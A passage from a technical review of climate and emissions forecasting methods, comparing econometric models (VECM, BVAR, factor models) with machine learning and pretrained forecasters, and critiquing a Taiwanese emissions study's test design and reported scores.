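| Low | 2.50 | 1.32–2.32 | 0.26 | 0.40–0.69 |
| Intermediate | 3.71 | 2.14–3.57 | 0.41 | 0.50–0.81 |
| High | 5.20 | 3.07–5.03 | 0.59 | 0.58–0.92 |
| Very high | 5.98 | 3.56–6.22 | 0.69 | 0.69–1.05 |

The warming projections are high partly because the model uses data from the warm years 2015–2023, which the IPCC scenarios treat as future. Castle and colleagues attribute the low sea-level projections to the model's simplification of combining the expansion of warming water with melting land ice. Greenland and Antarctica have only recently begun to contribute much, and a linear model fitted to past data cannot predict that an ice sheet will start to melt faster. Allowing for future breaks as frequent and large as past ones widened the forecast ranges far more than allowing for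 errors in the estimated coefficients.

### Emissions and squared income

For emissions, no physical law fixes the long-run relation. Many economists have used the environmental Kuznets curve instead. As de Juan, Poncela and colleagues (2022), in *Economic activity and climate change*, explain, this is the hypothesis that pollution first rises with income per person and then falls. The usual regression is

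$$\ln e_t = a + b_1 x_t + b_2 x_t^2 + u_t$$

where $e_t$ is emissions per person and $x_t$ is the log of income per person. If $b_2$ is negative, emissions peak at $x = -b_1/(2b_2)$.

Log income is usually close to I(1), and many studies treat its square as a second I(1) variable and run standard cointegration tests. The econometrician Martin Wagner objected that the square of an I(1) series is not I(1). If $x_t$ is a random walk with shocks $\varepsilon_t$, the change in its square is

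$$\Delta x_t^2 = 2x_{t-1}\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_t^2$$

The change in $x_t^2$ includes the term $2x_{t-1}\Delta x_t$, which grows with the level of $x$. If $x$ is a random walk that starts at zero with normal shocks of variance 1, the variance of the change in its square is 38 in the tenth period and 398 in the hundredth. Differencing again does not make the square stationary. Standard theory also assumes that each regressor has its own stochastic trend, but the square depends entirely on $x$. The usual critical values therefore do not apply, and a test may find a Kuznets curve that does not exist. Wagner developed estimators and tests for regressions that contain powers of an I(1) variable. He and his co-authors later proved that one standard estimator still works in large samples when researchers treat the square as I(1), so the tests are probably the greater concern.

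The problem is easy to miss because log income and its square look almost the same on a chart. If income per person rises steadily from about $8,000 to $36,000, the correlation between the two is above 0.999. The estimated turning point depends on the tiny part of the square that is not a linear function of log income, so a few unusual years can change the estimate a lot.

Even a valid regression may forecast badly, because a parabola falls ever more steeply after its peak, and data from before the peak cannot confirm such a decline. With $b_2 = -0.5$, emissions per person would be 21 per cent below the peak when income reached twice its turning-point value, and 62 per cent below at four times that value.

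### UK emissions since 1860

The UK has one of the longest emissions records. By 2013, its emissions per person had fallen below their 1860 level, although real incomes were about seven times as high. No fixed relation between income and emissions could describe both the rise in emissions and their later fall. David Hendry describes a model of this record in *Forecasting*, a large collective review (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020). An algorithm selected the model using annual data for 1860–2011 on carbon dioxide emissions, coal and oil use, the capital stock and GDP, together with lags and nonlinear terms.

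World wars and miners' strikes caused large outliers in these data, while new laws and technologies caused lasting shifts. Hendry again used indicator saturation at the 0.1 per cent level. The procedure found many outliers and four permanent steps, which coincided with major policy changes such as the Climate Change Act of 2008. Once the model included them, emissions were cointegrated with the other variables.

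Without the steps, the model would keep predicting a return to the old level of emissions, much as a VECM does after its normal gap shifts. The version with steps did better in Hendry's forecasts for 2012–2017, but that is only one six-year period, and emissions happened to stay on the new path. The method also needs data from after each change. A law passed in 2008 leaves at most three full years of observations by 2011, and a model cannot detect a law that has not yet affected emissions. *Econometric Forecasting of Climate Change* (Castle, 2024) lists the financial crisis, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as recent shifts that nobody anticipated.

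### Nowcasts of US emissions

Official emissions figures are published so late that even last year's total may need a forecast. For US states, the delay is about two years and three months. Factor models suit this problem because they can draw on many economic series that come out sooner.

Bennedsen, Hillebrand and Koopman (2021) searched a large set of macroeconomic series and found that industrial production in manufacturing and in residential utilities best explained US carbon dioxide emissions. They used a dynamic factor model to forecast these production indices from the wider economy, and a separate equation to convert the forecasts into emissions. With data through September 2019, the combined model estimated that emissions would fall by about 2.6 per cent that year. They reported that its out-of-sample forecasts compared well with those of competing univariate and multivariate models.

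If power stations switch from coal to gas, emissions fall while utilities' output stays the same. An equation that forecasts emissions from production will then be wrong until someone re-estimates it.

Garrón and Ramos (2025), in *High-frequency Density Nowcasts of U.S. State-Level Carbon Dioxide Emissions*, nowcast emissions growth for the 50 states and the District of Columbia. They first predict the annual growth of energy use per person, which official statistics report about nine months before emissions. The predictors are quarterly income, monthly electricity sales and a weekly index of economic conditions that comes from a dynamic factor model. A separate coefficient for each of 52 weeks would overfit, so they constrain the weekly coefficients to a smooth curve with only a few parameters. A second equation uses the energy forecast to predict percentiles of emissions growth.

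The test covered 2009–2018 and used only the series that would have been available on each forecast date, though with later revisions included. The best versions combined the weekly index with electricity sales. The energy forecasts improved on the historical average by about 60 per cent in some states, but the gains varied widely. Better energy forecasts also led to better emissions forecasts, although a model that predicted emissions directly did slightly better, especially for the lower percentiles.

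The historical average is an easy benchmark to beat in a decade when many states' growth rates were moving away from their earlier levels. An autoregression for each state would have been a harder benchmark. The panel has about 500 state-year outcomes, but national fuel prices and recessions affect all the states at once, so the panel provides less evidence than 500 independent outcomes would.

### The European carbon market

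In the EU's carbon market, power stations and factories must hold a permit for each tonne they emit. *What drives the European carbon market* (Bastianin, Mirto and colleagues, 2024) forecasts permit prices and firms' verified emissions, using monthly data from June 2012 to September 2023. The baseline BVAR has three variables (the real carbon price, emissions and industrial production), one lag and a Minnesota prior. Other versions replace industrial production with factors from 21 series on energy prices, industry, permit auctions and the weather. The table gives the RMSE of the emissions forecasts relative to that of a no-change forecast, over 58 test months from December 2018.

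| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline BVAR, constant variance | 1.241 | 1.252 | 1.238 | 1.129 |
| Baseline BVAR, stochastic volatility | 1.019 | 0.986 | 0.956 | 0.926 |
| One-factor BVAR, stochastic volatility | 1.029 | 0.989 | 0.958 | 0.929 |
| AR(1), stochastic volatility | 1.005 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The baseline model's error at one year was more than 7 per cent lower than that of a no-change forecast when the model included stochastic volatility, and 13 per cent higher when it did not. The pandemic probably explains the difference, because stochastic volatility gives less weight to extreme months and Bastianin and colleagues made no other adjustment for the pandemic. Adding the factors to the baseline model did not improve its forecasts.

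The 7 per cent gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because monthly emissions data do not exist. Firms report emissions once a year, and Bastianin and colleagues spread each annual total over the months in line with industrial production. The BVAR then used industrial production to forecast these monthly values, so it may partly have recovered a pattern the interpolation created. Every monthly value for 2020 also depends on an annual total that firms reported only in 2021. The 58 test months contain only about five annual totals, and the researchers had to reuse the 2022 total for 2023.

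The carbon price is a real monthly series, and the models without stochastic volatility forecast it well. At one year, the baseline BVAR's error was 18 per cent lower than that of the no-change forecast. A Bayesian autoregression using only past prices reduced the error by 17 per cent, so emissions and industrial production added very little accuracy. The one-factor BVAR was more accurate than the analysts at the London Stock Exchange Group in 15 of 19 one-year-ahead forecasts but, like the traders in the group's survey, largely failed to predict the steep rise in the price in 2021 and 2022.

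## Accuracy on short annual series

Forecasters with annual data often have fewer than fifty observations. With 46 years of data on four series, such as emissions and the use of coal, oil and gas, a VAR with three lags has 43 usable observations to estimate the 13 coefficients in each equation. A direct regression ten years ahead also has 13 coefficients but only 34 usable observations. A neural network with the same 12 lagged values as inputs and one hidden layer of 10 units has 141 coefficients.

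A simple formula shows roughly how much accuracy this costs. Suppose the inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution and the shocks have variance $\sigma^2$. With $T$ observations and $k$ coefficients, including the constant, the expected squared error of a least-squares forecast is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{(T+1)(T-2)}{T\,(T-k-1)}$$

For 43 observations and 13 coefficients this is $1.45\sigma^2$, so the RMSE is 20 per cent higher than it would be with known coefficients. With one lag, there are 45 observations for 5 coefficients, and the increase is 6 per cent. The second and third lags therefore improve the forecast only if they remove more than about 12 per cent of the error. The true increases will differ because annual series are autocorrelated, but they are large enough that a simpler model can forecast better even when the larger one is correct.

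### Sample size and the ranking of methods

In 2018 Spyros Makridakis and colleagues reported that most machine-learning methods failed to beat a seasonal random walk on 1,045 monthly series, which had 118 observations on average. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, suspected that the shortness of the series explained this result. They tested ten methods on 90 series of 1,000 observations each. They fitted each method to the first 18 observations, forecast the next one, added its actual value to the training data and repeated this to the end of the series. Five of the methods were statistical, including ARIMA and exponential smoothing, and five were machine-learning methods, including a random forest, a Gaussian process and a penalised linear regression.

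The statistical methods ranked higher in small samples, including those of up to 144 observations that Makridakis and colleagues had used. The machine learning methods overtook them as the samples grew, but in forecasts of the next 18 periods they only matched the statistical methods, even with close to 1,000 observations.

The machine-learning methods started the experiment at a disadvantage, because each used ten lags and the first fit had only eight rows for ten inputs. The series also came at various frequencies, so the sample size at which these methods moved ahead is a poor guide to annual data. The differences were modest. Average one-step-ahead ranks over the whole experiment ran from 5.11 for the best machine-learning method, a rule-based regression, to 6.28 for the seasonal random walk, with ARIMA at 5.26. Still, a 46-year series is well within the range of lengths where the statistical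 methods did better.

*GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn, 2025) also found that econometric models tended to beat machine learning on quarterly GDP. The best machine-learning methods, the lasso and the elastic net, are both linear and could beat the econometric models. The paper attributes the weaker performance of complex nonlinear methods to overfitting on short GDP series. Annual series have a quarter as many observations over the same period.

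### Yearly series in the M competitions

The M competitions, which Makridakis began in 1982, compare forecasting methods on large collections of series. The simple Theta method, which is equivalent to exponential smoothing with drift, won the third competition in 2000. The fourth, M4, took place in 2018 and included forecasts up to six years ahead for 23,000 yearly series, which typically had about thirty observations each. The organisers measured errors relative to a no-change forecast, which scores 1. On the yearly series, Theta scored 0.872 and ARIMA 0.892. A small neural network that the organisers fitted to each series separately scored 1.288, much worse than the no-change forecast.

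The best yearly score among the leading entries, 0.778, nevertheless came from Slawek Smyl's winning entry, which combined exponential smoothing for each series with a recurrent neural network trained on many series together. The runner-up, at 0.799, used a large collection of series to learn how to weight several statistical forecasts. Learning across series therefore seems to matter more for yearly data than whether a method is statistical or machine learning. These contests were univariate, though, so they provide no evidence on VECMs, BVARs or dynamic factor models.

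### Pretrained forecasters with 24 or 48 observations

Pretrained forecasters rely most on learning across series, since they estimate no coefficients from the new series. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested TimesFM-3, a model with 330 million coefficients that Google released in August 2026, on 7,200 artificial series. The series were generated for the study, so the model could not have seen the outcomes in training, though its training data did include other artificial series.

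The table shows results for three of their nine processes, chosen because they resemble annual economic or emissions data. Each figure is the mean absolute error over the next 12 periods, divided by the average one-period change in the training data.

| Process | Observations | No change | ARIMA | Exponential smoothing | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit root with drift | 24 | 4.41 | 5.28 | 4.89 | 4.66 |
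| Unit root with drift | 48 | 4.25 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 4.27 |
| Unit root with drift | 200 | 4.51 | 4.20 | 4.28 | 4.30 |
| Permanent shift in level | 24 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Permanent shift in level | 48 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Growth that levels off | 24 | 5.42 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 1.14 |
| Growth that levels off | 48 | 4.24 | 1.08 | 1.60 | 0.75 |

An ARIMA process generated the first set of series, yet automatic ARIMA had the highest error of these four methods at 24 and 48 observations. On the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes with 24 observations, having to choose the number of lags raised the error by 10 to 14 per cent compared with an ARIMA given the correct number. This explains only part of the gap to the no-change forecast, so errors in the estimated coefficients must matter too.

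TimesFM-3 did well on growth that levels off, the pattern that emissions per head follow in many richer countries. But it had no clear advantage on the trending series, or over ARIMA on levelling-growth series with 24 observations. Its largest gains over ARIMA were on seasonal series with only two years of monthly data, whereas annual series have no seasonal pattern to estimate.

Long projections are riskier. In a version of the experiment with 48-period forecasts, Ebrahim and colleagues gave the models 200 observations of a series that had levelled off at a value near 200. TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last period and Chronos-2's to 146, although nothing in the process implied a decline. The no-change forecast was far more accurate than either. TimesFM-3 looked dependable only up to about 24 steps, and an annual projection from 2022 to 2050 requires 28.

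Few tests of pretrained models use real annual data. Four of the 100 forecasting tasks in *fev-bench* (2025) are yearly. The largest of these by number of forecasts cover life expectancy and the carbon dioxide emissions of 191 countries. The emissions task has a median of 60 years of data and nine test windows of five years each. Across all 100 tasks, Chronos-2 reduced the average scaled error by 35.5 per cent compared with a seasonal no-change forecast, while an ensemble of statistical methods reduced it by 16.4 per cent. These averages are weak evidence about emissions forecasts because most of the tasks are hourly, daily or weekly. None of the 21 models was a VECM, a BVAR or a dynamic factor model.

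### Pooling countries

A forecaster can also pool annual data from many countries to train a new model. *Deciphering Long‐Term Economic Growth* (Mar Oo, Lin and Kakinaka, 2025) compared five machine-learning models, including a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees, on data from 109 countries from 1961 to 2019. The neural network did best, and at horizons of six to ten years it explained on average 89 per cent of the variance out of sample.

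Differences between countries may account for much of this accuracy, which would otherwise be remarkable for a long-range growth forecast. Suppose average growth varies across countries with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and growth within each country varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 point. A forecast that gives each country its own average every year explains 80 per cent of the pooled variance without predicting any change in growth. Consistent with this explanation, Mar Oo and colleagues found that the most important inputs at four to ten years ahead were GDP per person and a variable that works much like a country label.

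How the researchers split the sample also matters, because a random split would let a model train on the years around each test year. They did not compare the five machine-learning models with a linear model that has a separate constant for each country, although that would be the natural way to test whether nonlinearity helped.

Linear models can also pool data across countries. *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022) combined more than a century of data on GDP per person in many countries. Pooling gave narrower forecast ranges than modelling each country alone, but the ranges for growth over 100 years were still very wide.

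A pooled dataset can be less informative than its number of rows suggests. *Stacked Ensemble Learning for Economic Growth Forecasting* (Jabrayilli, 2026) uses a combination of models trained on 85 countries from 1990 to 2022, or about 2,800 country-years if none are missing. Those rows still cover only 33 years, with one global financial crisis and one pandemic.

### Taiwan's emissions per head

*Decade-long Emission Forecasting with an Ensemble Model in Taiwan* (Hung and Abdullah, 2025) is unusual in testing all three econometric families against machine learning on the same annual data. The target is carbon dioxide emissions per person. After differencing, the training data cover the 46 years from 1967 to 2012, and the test data cover 2013–2022. The paper puts the number of models at 21, of which 10 use only past emissions and 11 also use total consumption of gas, coal and oil. The table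 gives the main results in tonnes per person. Actual emissions averaged about 12 tonnes.

| Model | Mean absolute error | RMSE | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward neural network | 0.189 | 0.254 | 0.531 |
| Support vector regression | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.431 |
| Random forest | 0.488 | 0.633 | 1.320 |
| ARIMA | 0.568 | 0.778 | 1.733 |
| Elastic net | 0.616 | 0.802 | 1.669 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 0.716 | 0.887 | 1.589 |
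| Ridge regression | 1.109 | 1.421 | 2.734 |
| BVAR | 1.110 | 1.443 | 2.868 |
| VECM | 1.130 | 1.444 | 2.767 |
| DFM | 1.131 | 1.445 | 2.769 |
| Naive | 1.152 | 1.369 | 2.392 |

Taken at face value, the neural network's error was a sixth of the BVAR's, and the econometric models barely beat a naive forecast. Hung and Abdullah then combined the network, the support vector regression and the random forest into an ensemble with a mean absolute error of 0.166. They conclude that models with several variables are more accurate. But the median error was 0.96 for the models with fuel data and about 1.04 for those without, so their conclusion depends almost entirely on the two or three best models.

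The Monte Carlo and macroeconomic evidence gives no reason to expect a neural network to win by this much with 46 years of data. It therefore makes sense to check what information each model had before accepting the result.

### One year ahead or ten

Hung and Abdullah describe the test as a ten-year forecast. In a true ten-year forecast, a model fitted through 2012 would have to predict fuel use as well as emissions for every later year. The paper gives the models three years of lagged data but does not explain where the lagged values for the test years came from. There are at least three possibilities:

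1. The models forecast fuel use and emissions themselves and fed those forecasts back in.
2. They received actual lagged values each year, which makes the test a series of ten one-year-ahead forecasts.
3. They received actual fuel use for the year being forecast.

Using fuel data from the same year as the emissions would make the task much easier, because statisticians calculate emissions from fossil fuels largely by multiplying the amount of each fuel burned by its carbon content. A model with those data mostly has to estimate the multipliers.

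The best models probably received some actual data from the test years. The paper describes the ensemble as "capable of predicting even the slightest fluctuations in emission trends", but those fluctuations include the effects of a pandemic that began in 2020, which no model could have predicted from 2012. Yet the neural network's largest error in ten years was only 0.53 tonnes, less than 5 per cent of emissions.

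Ridge regression was as inaccurate as the BVAR, which casts doubt on the idea that every model received same-year fuel use. The link between fuel use and emissions is close to linear, so ridge should have done well with that information. A very strong penalty could explain its inaccuracy, as could giving different models different inputs, but the published results are not enough to tell which.

If the learners forecast one year ahead from actual data, the naive forecast should do the same. The paper does not report such a benchmark, but its projections allow a rough estimate of the benchmark's error. In the ensemble's projections for 2023–2032, emissions change by an average of 0.16 tonnes a year. Repeating the previous year's value on such a path would give a mean absolute error of 0.16, slightly lower than the ensemble's 0.166 in the test. Actual emissions are probably less smooth than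 the projections, so the benchmark's real error could be higher, but it would still be far below 1.152.

Even the reported naive forecast is ambiguous, because Hung and Abdullah differenced the data before fitting the models and do not specify whether the naive method repeated the last level or the last change. Repeating the last level gives a flat line, as does simple exponential smoothing on levels. If both forecasts were flat, their largest errors, 2.392 and 1.589, would put them at least 0.8 tonnes apart, which is a large gap for two methods that both start from the most recent data.

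Hung and Abdullah also do not explain how they "shifted the dataset" to make their projections. The projected path dips in 2030 and partly recovers in 2031, ten years after the 2020 pandemic dip and the increase that Taiwan's environment ministry reported for 2021. Inputs that were ten years old would produce this pattern. It may be a coincidence, but if the inputs were that old, the projections come from a different forecasting task than the one the test scored.

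### Tuning and stacking

Hung and Abdullah report "extensive hyperparameter optimizations" but describe only a training set and a test set. If they used the test-set errors to choose settings, the reported accuracy is too high.

Selecting the most accurate of many models can produce a low error by chance. Suppose 21 models are equally accurate, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. Each has an expected mean absolute error of 0.80, but over ten years the lowest of the 21 would be just under 0.5. With a thousand models, the lowest would be about 0.3. Real models make similar errors, so chance separates them less. Selection could therefore explain part of the neural network's lead, but probably not an error one-sixth as large as the BVAR's.

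The ensemble also needs a validation sample, because it uses a linear regression to weight the three learners' forecasts. The paper does not identify the data used to estimate those weights. If they were estimated on test-year outcomes, the regression would fit four coefficients to the same ten observations used to score it. If they were estimated on the learners' fitted values from the training years, the regression would favour whichever learner had overfitted most. Using forecasts for years within the training period that the learners had not yet seen would avoid both problems. The abstract reports "no signs of overfitting", but the results include no training errors to compare with the test errors.

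### Why the three econometric models score alike

The BVAR, VECM and DFM have mean absolute errors within 0.021 tonnes of one another, and RMSEs within 0.002. Ridge regression's errors are almost as close. Such different methods would be unlikely to have such similar errors if each were fitting a different pattern in the data.

The most likely explanation is that all four continued the past upward trend. When a stationary model forecasts changes, its forecasts soon settle at the average past change, so the forecast level rises in a nearly straight line. Suppose the line rises by 0.2 tonnes a year while actual emissions stay flat. The errors then grow from 0.2 to 2.0 and average 1.1, very close to the reported figures. The largest reported errors are nearer 2.8, which would fit a fall in emissions towards the end. Hung and Abdullah mention that the BVAR predicted a continuous rise.

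If so, the three scores reflect one shared error and are not separate evidence against shrinkage, long-run relations and common factors. The ranking also depends on the decade, because a model that keeps forecasting growth will do badly when growth stops and would have done much better in the 1980s.

Data preparation adds to the uncertainty. Based on ADF and KPSS tests, Hung and Abdullah differenced emissions and oil use once, and gas and coal use twice. This treats gas and coal use as I(2), but a standard VECM requires series that are at most I(1). If they fitted the VECM to the original levels, the gas and coal series violated this requirement according to their own tests. If they used the differenced series, these were already stationary, and differencing had removed the long-run relation between the levels. They do not report which data they used for the VECM or its cointegrating rank.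 With 46 observations, a rank test without a small-sample correction could easily have found a false relation.

Differencing twice also hides the link between fuel and emissions. If coal use rises by 10 terawatt-hours every year, its second difference is zero, even though the extra coal raises emissions every year. The input that matches a change in emissions is the first difference of coal use.

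The DFM had only four series to extract common factors from. The paper does not specify the tightness or centre of the BVAR's prior. Readers therefore cannot tell whether better versions of the three models would have been more accurate.

### Errors in the published scores

Two of the 21 announced models, the method based on Fourier transforms and the plain VAR, have no score. The VAR's forecast appears only in a chart. Its missing score matters because the VAR is the natural benchmark for both the BVAR and the VECM.

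The table of univariate models has two rows labelled ARIMA. The second, presumably the seasonal version, has a mean absolute error of 0.061 and a largest error of 1.669. These figures cannot both be right, because a single error of 1.669 in ten years makes the mean at least 0.167. The row's other scores, including the largest error, are almost the same as the elastic net's, so 0.061 may be a misprint for something near 0.61.

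The symmetric percentage errors seem to follow two definitions. One divides the error by the average of the forecast and the actual value, and the other divides it by their sum, which gives half the result. When errors are small, the first should be close to the ordinary percentage error. The ordinary and symmetric errors are 1.589 and 1.606 per cent for the neural network, but 1.940 and 0.974 per cent for the support vector regression. On the network's definition, the support vector regression would score about 1.95 per cent and rank behind the network. Most of the univariate models also have symmetric errors about half the expected size, so the two tables can't be validly compared on this measure.

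The study can't support a ranking of econometric models and machine learning until someone reruns it with a documented information set, but these problems don't prove that the neural network forecast badly.

### Other emissions studies

*Forecasting emissions through Kaya identity using Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Browne, Lima and colleagues, 2021) compared a small neural network with a VAR for 15 European countries, using annual data from 1971 to 2019. The Kaya identity expresses emissions as the product of population, GDP per person, energy per unit of GDP and emissions per unit of energy, so the growth rate of emissions is approximately the sum of the growth rates of these factors. If the four factors grow by 0.5, 1.5, −2 and −1 per cent, emissions fall by about 1 per cent. The network learned how fast these factors and three shares of electricity production change at any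 point, and a numerical solver then used those rates to compute their future path.

The VAR was more accurate than the network at very short horizons but less accurate at long ones, where the network's errors also varied less between countries. This pattern is more plausible than the Taiwanese result, but the benchmark was weak. If the VAR used the same seven variables, its inputs included three shares that always add up to one, so least squares could not separate their effects from the constant. Browne and colleagues did not include a BVAR, VECM or no-change forecast. They also tuned some settings by hand and scored the models on what they call the validation set, with no further test period.

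They also trained one network on several countries. Without country labels, the network sometimes produced an average of all the countries' paths. Adding labels improved the forecasts, much as the country variable did for Mar Oo and colleagues.

*Machine Learning Techniques for Multifactor Analysis of National Carbon Dioxide Emissions* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 countries from 1992 to 2019. Its regression on three principal components explained 94 per cent of the variance in emissions. The ten inputs included total fossil fuel consumption, population and GDP, so most of the fit could come from large countries burning more fuel and emitting more. The study used such data reasonably to explain emissions and identify their drivers, but the 94 per cent is not comparable with the accuracy of a forecast for a year whose fuel use is still unknown.

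Hung and Abdullah compare their percentage error of 1.4 with errors of 3.1 for India and 3.8 for Pakistan from other studies, but the countries, test years and horizons all differ. Even a no-change forecast will have a much lower percentage error for a country whose emissions barely move than for one whose emissions grow by 5 per cent a year.

### What ten forecast errors can establish

Even a flawless study of one country would have little statistical power over ten years. Suppose emissions follow a random walk and are forecast once, for each of the next ten years. The first year's shock affects all ten errors, the second year's affects nine, and so on. If the shocks have variance 1, the errors have an average variance of 5.5. Their mean has a variance of 3.85, compared with 0.55 if the errors were independent. For judging whether a model is biased, the ten errors therefore provide about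 as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

A wrong model can therefore beat the correct one quite often. Suppose the random walk has no drift and another model extrapolates a false trend of 0.3 a year. The no-change forecast is the best possible, yet the forecast with the false trend will have a lower RMSE in about a third of ten-year tests.

The Diebold-Mariano test does not solve this problem. Its usual correction for small samples multiplies the statistic by

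$$\sqrt{\frac{T + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/T}{T}}$$

where $T$ is the number of forecasts and $h$ the horizon. For ten forecasts made ten years ahead from successive starting years, this is exactly zero, so the test can never reject equal accuracy.

One-year-ahead forecasts are easier to test because their errors need not overlap. But suppose two models make independent, normally distributed errors and one has twice the RMSE of the other. With ten forecasts, the test statistic will typically be about 1.6, below the critical value of 2.26 for so few observations. The test would therefore usually fail to detect this difference, which is far larger than any that researchers find between good macroeconomic models.

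Published comparisons on short GDP series often find no statistically significant difference in accuracy between methods. *Temporal Disaggregation of GDP* (2025) tested a standard linear method for splitting GDP totals into shorter periods against an elastic net, boosted trees and a neural network. For China, with no lags or one lag, the smallest p-value in twelve comparisons was 0.17. Such results do not show that the methods are equally accurate.

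### A fair test

A better test would use many starting years, many countries and the same information for every model:

1. Use an expanding window that starts with about thirty years of data, and forecast one, five and ten years ahead.
2. Make every model forecast its own fuel use and GDP. In a separate test, give every model the actual values, to measure how well it converts fuel into emissions.
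3. Choose lags, penalties, priors, cointegrating ranks and ensemble weights using only the training years at each date.
4. Include a no-change forecast, a constant-growth forecast, an AR(1), a plain VAR and a linear regression on the same inputs as the learners.
5. Score each horizon separately, and average the differences in squared error across countries within each year before testing them.

With the Taiwanese data for 1965–2022, this gives 28 forecasts one year ahead, 24 five years ahead and 19 ten years ahead. The ten-year forecasts cover only two non-overlapping periods, so data from one country are not enough to determine which model is best at that horizon.

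As with the US states, adding countries provides less information than adding the same number of independent series. If forecast errors for 191 countries are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.3 with one another in each year, the countries provide about as much information as 11 independent ones for estimating average squared error. This is why the averaging within years matters.

Choosing settings inside the training period is also unreliable with so few years of data. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, used ten validation methods to choose among 50 models for each of 3,111 series, most of them daily with at least 500 observations. The chosen model later proved best only 7 to 10 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for a random choice. Its RMSE was on average only 0.3 to 0.6 per cent higher than the best model's, but the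 gap was considerably larger for shorter series. With 46 observations, averaging several reasonable models is probably safer than picking the apparent best.

Pretrained forecasters need a stricter cutoff date for test data. The real data in TimesFM-3's documented training collection end in November 2023, so an annual test that avoids overlap with them can use only outcomes from 2024 onwards. By the end of 2026, that allows at most two complete years per country, and fewer where emissions figures are published late.
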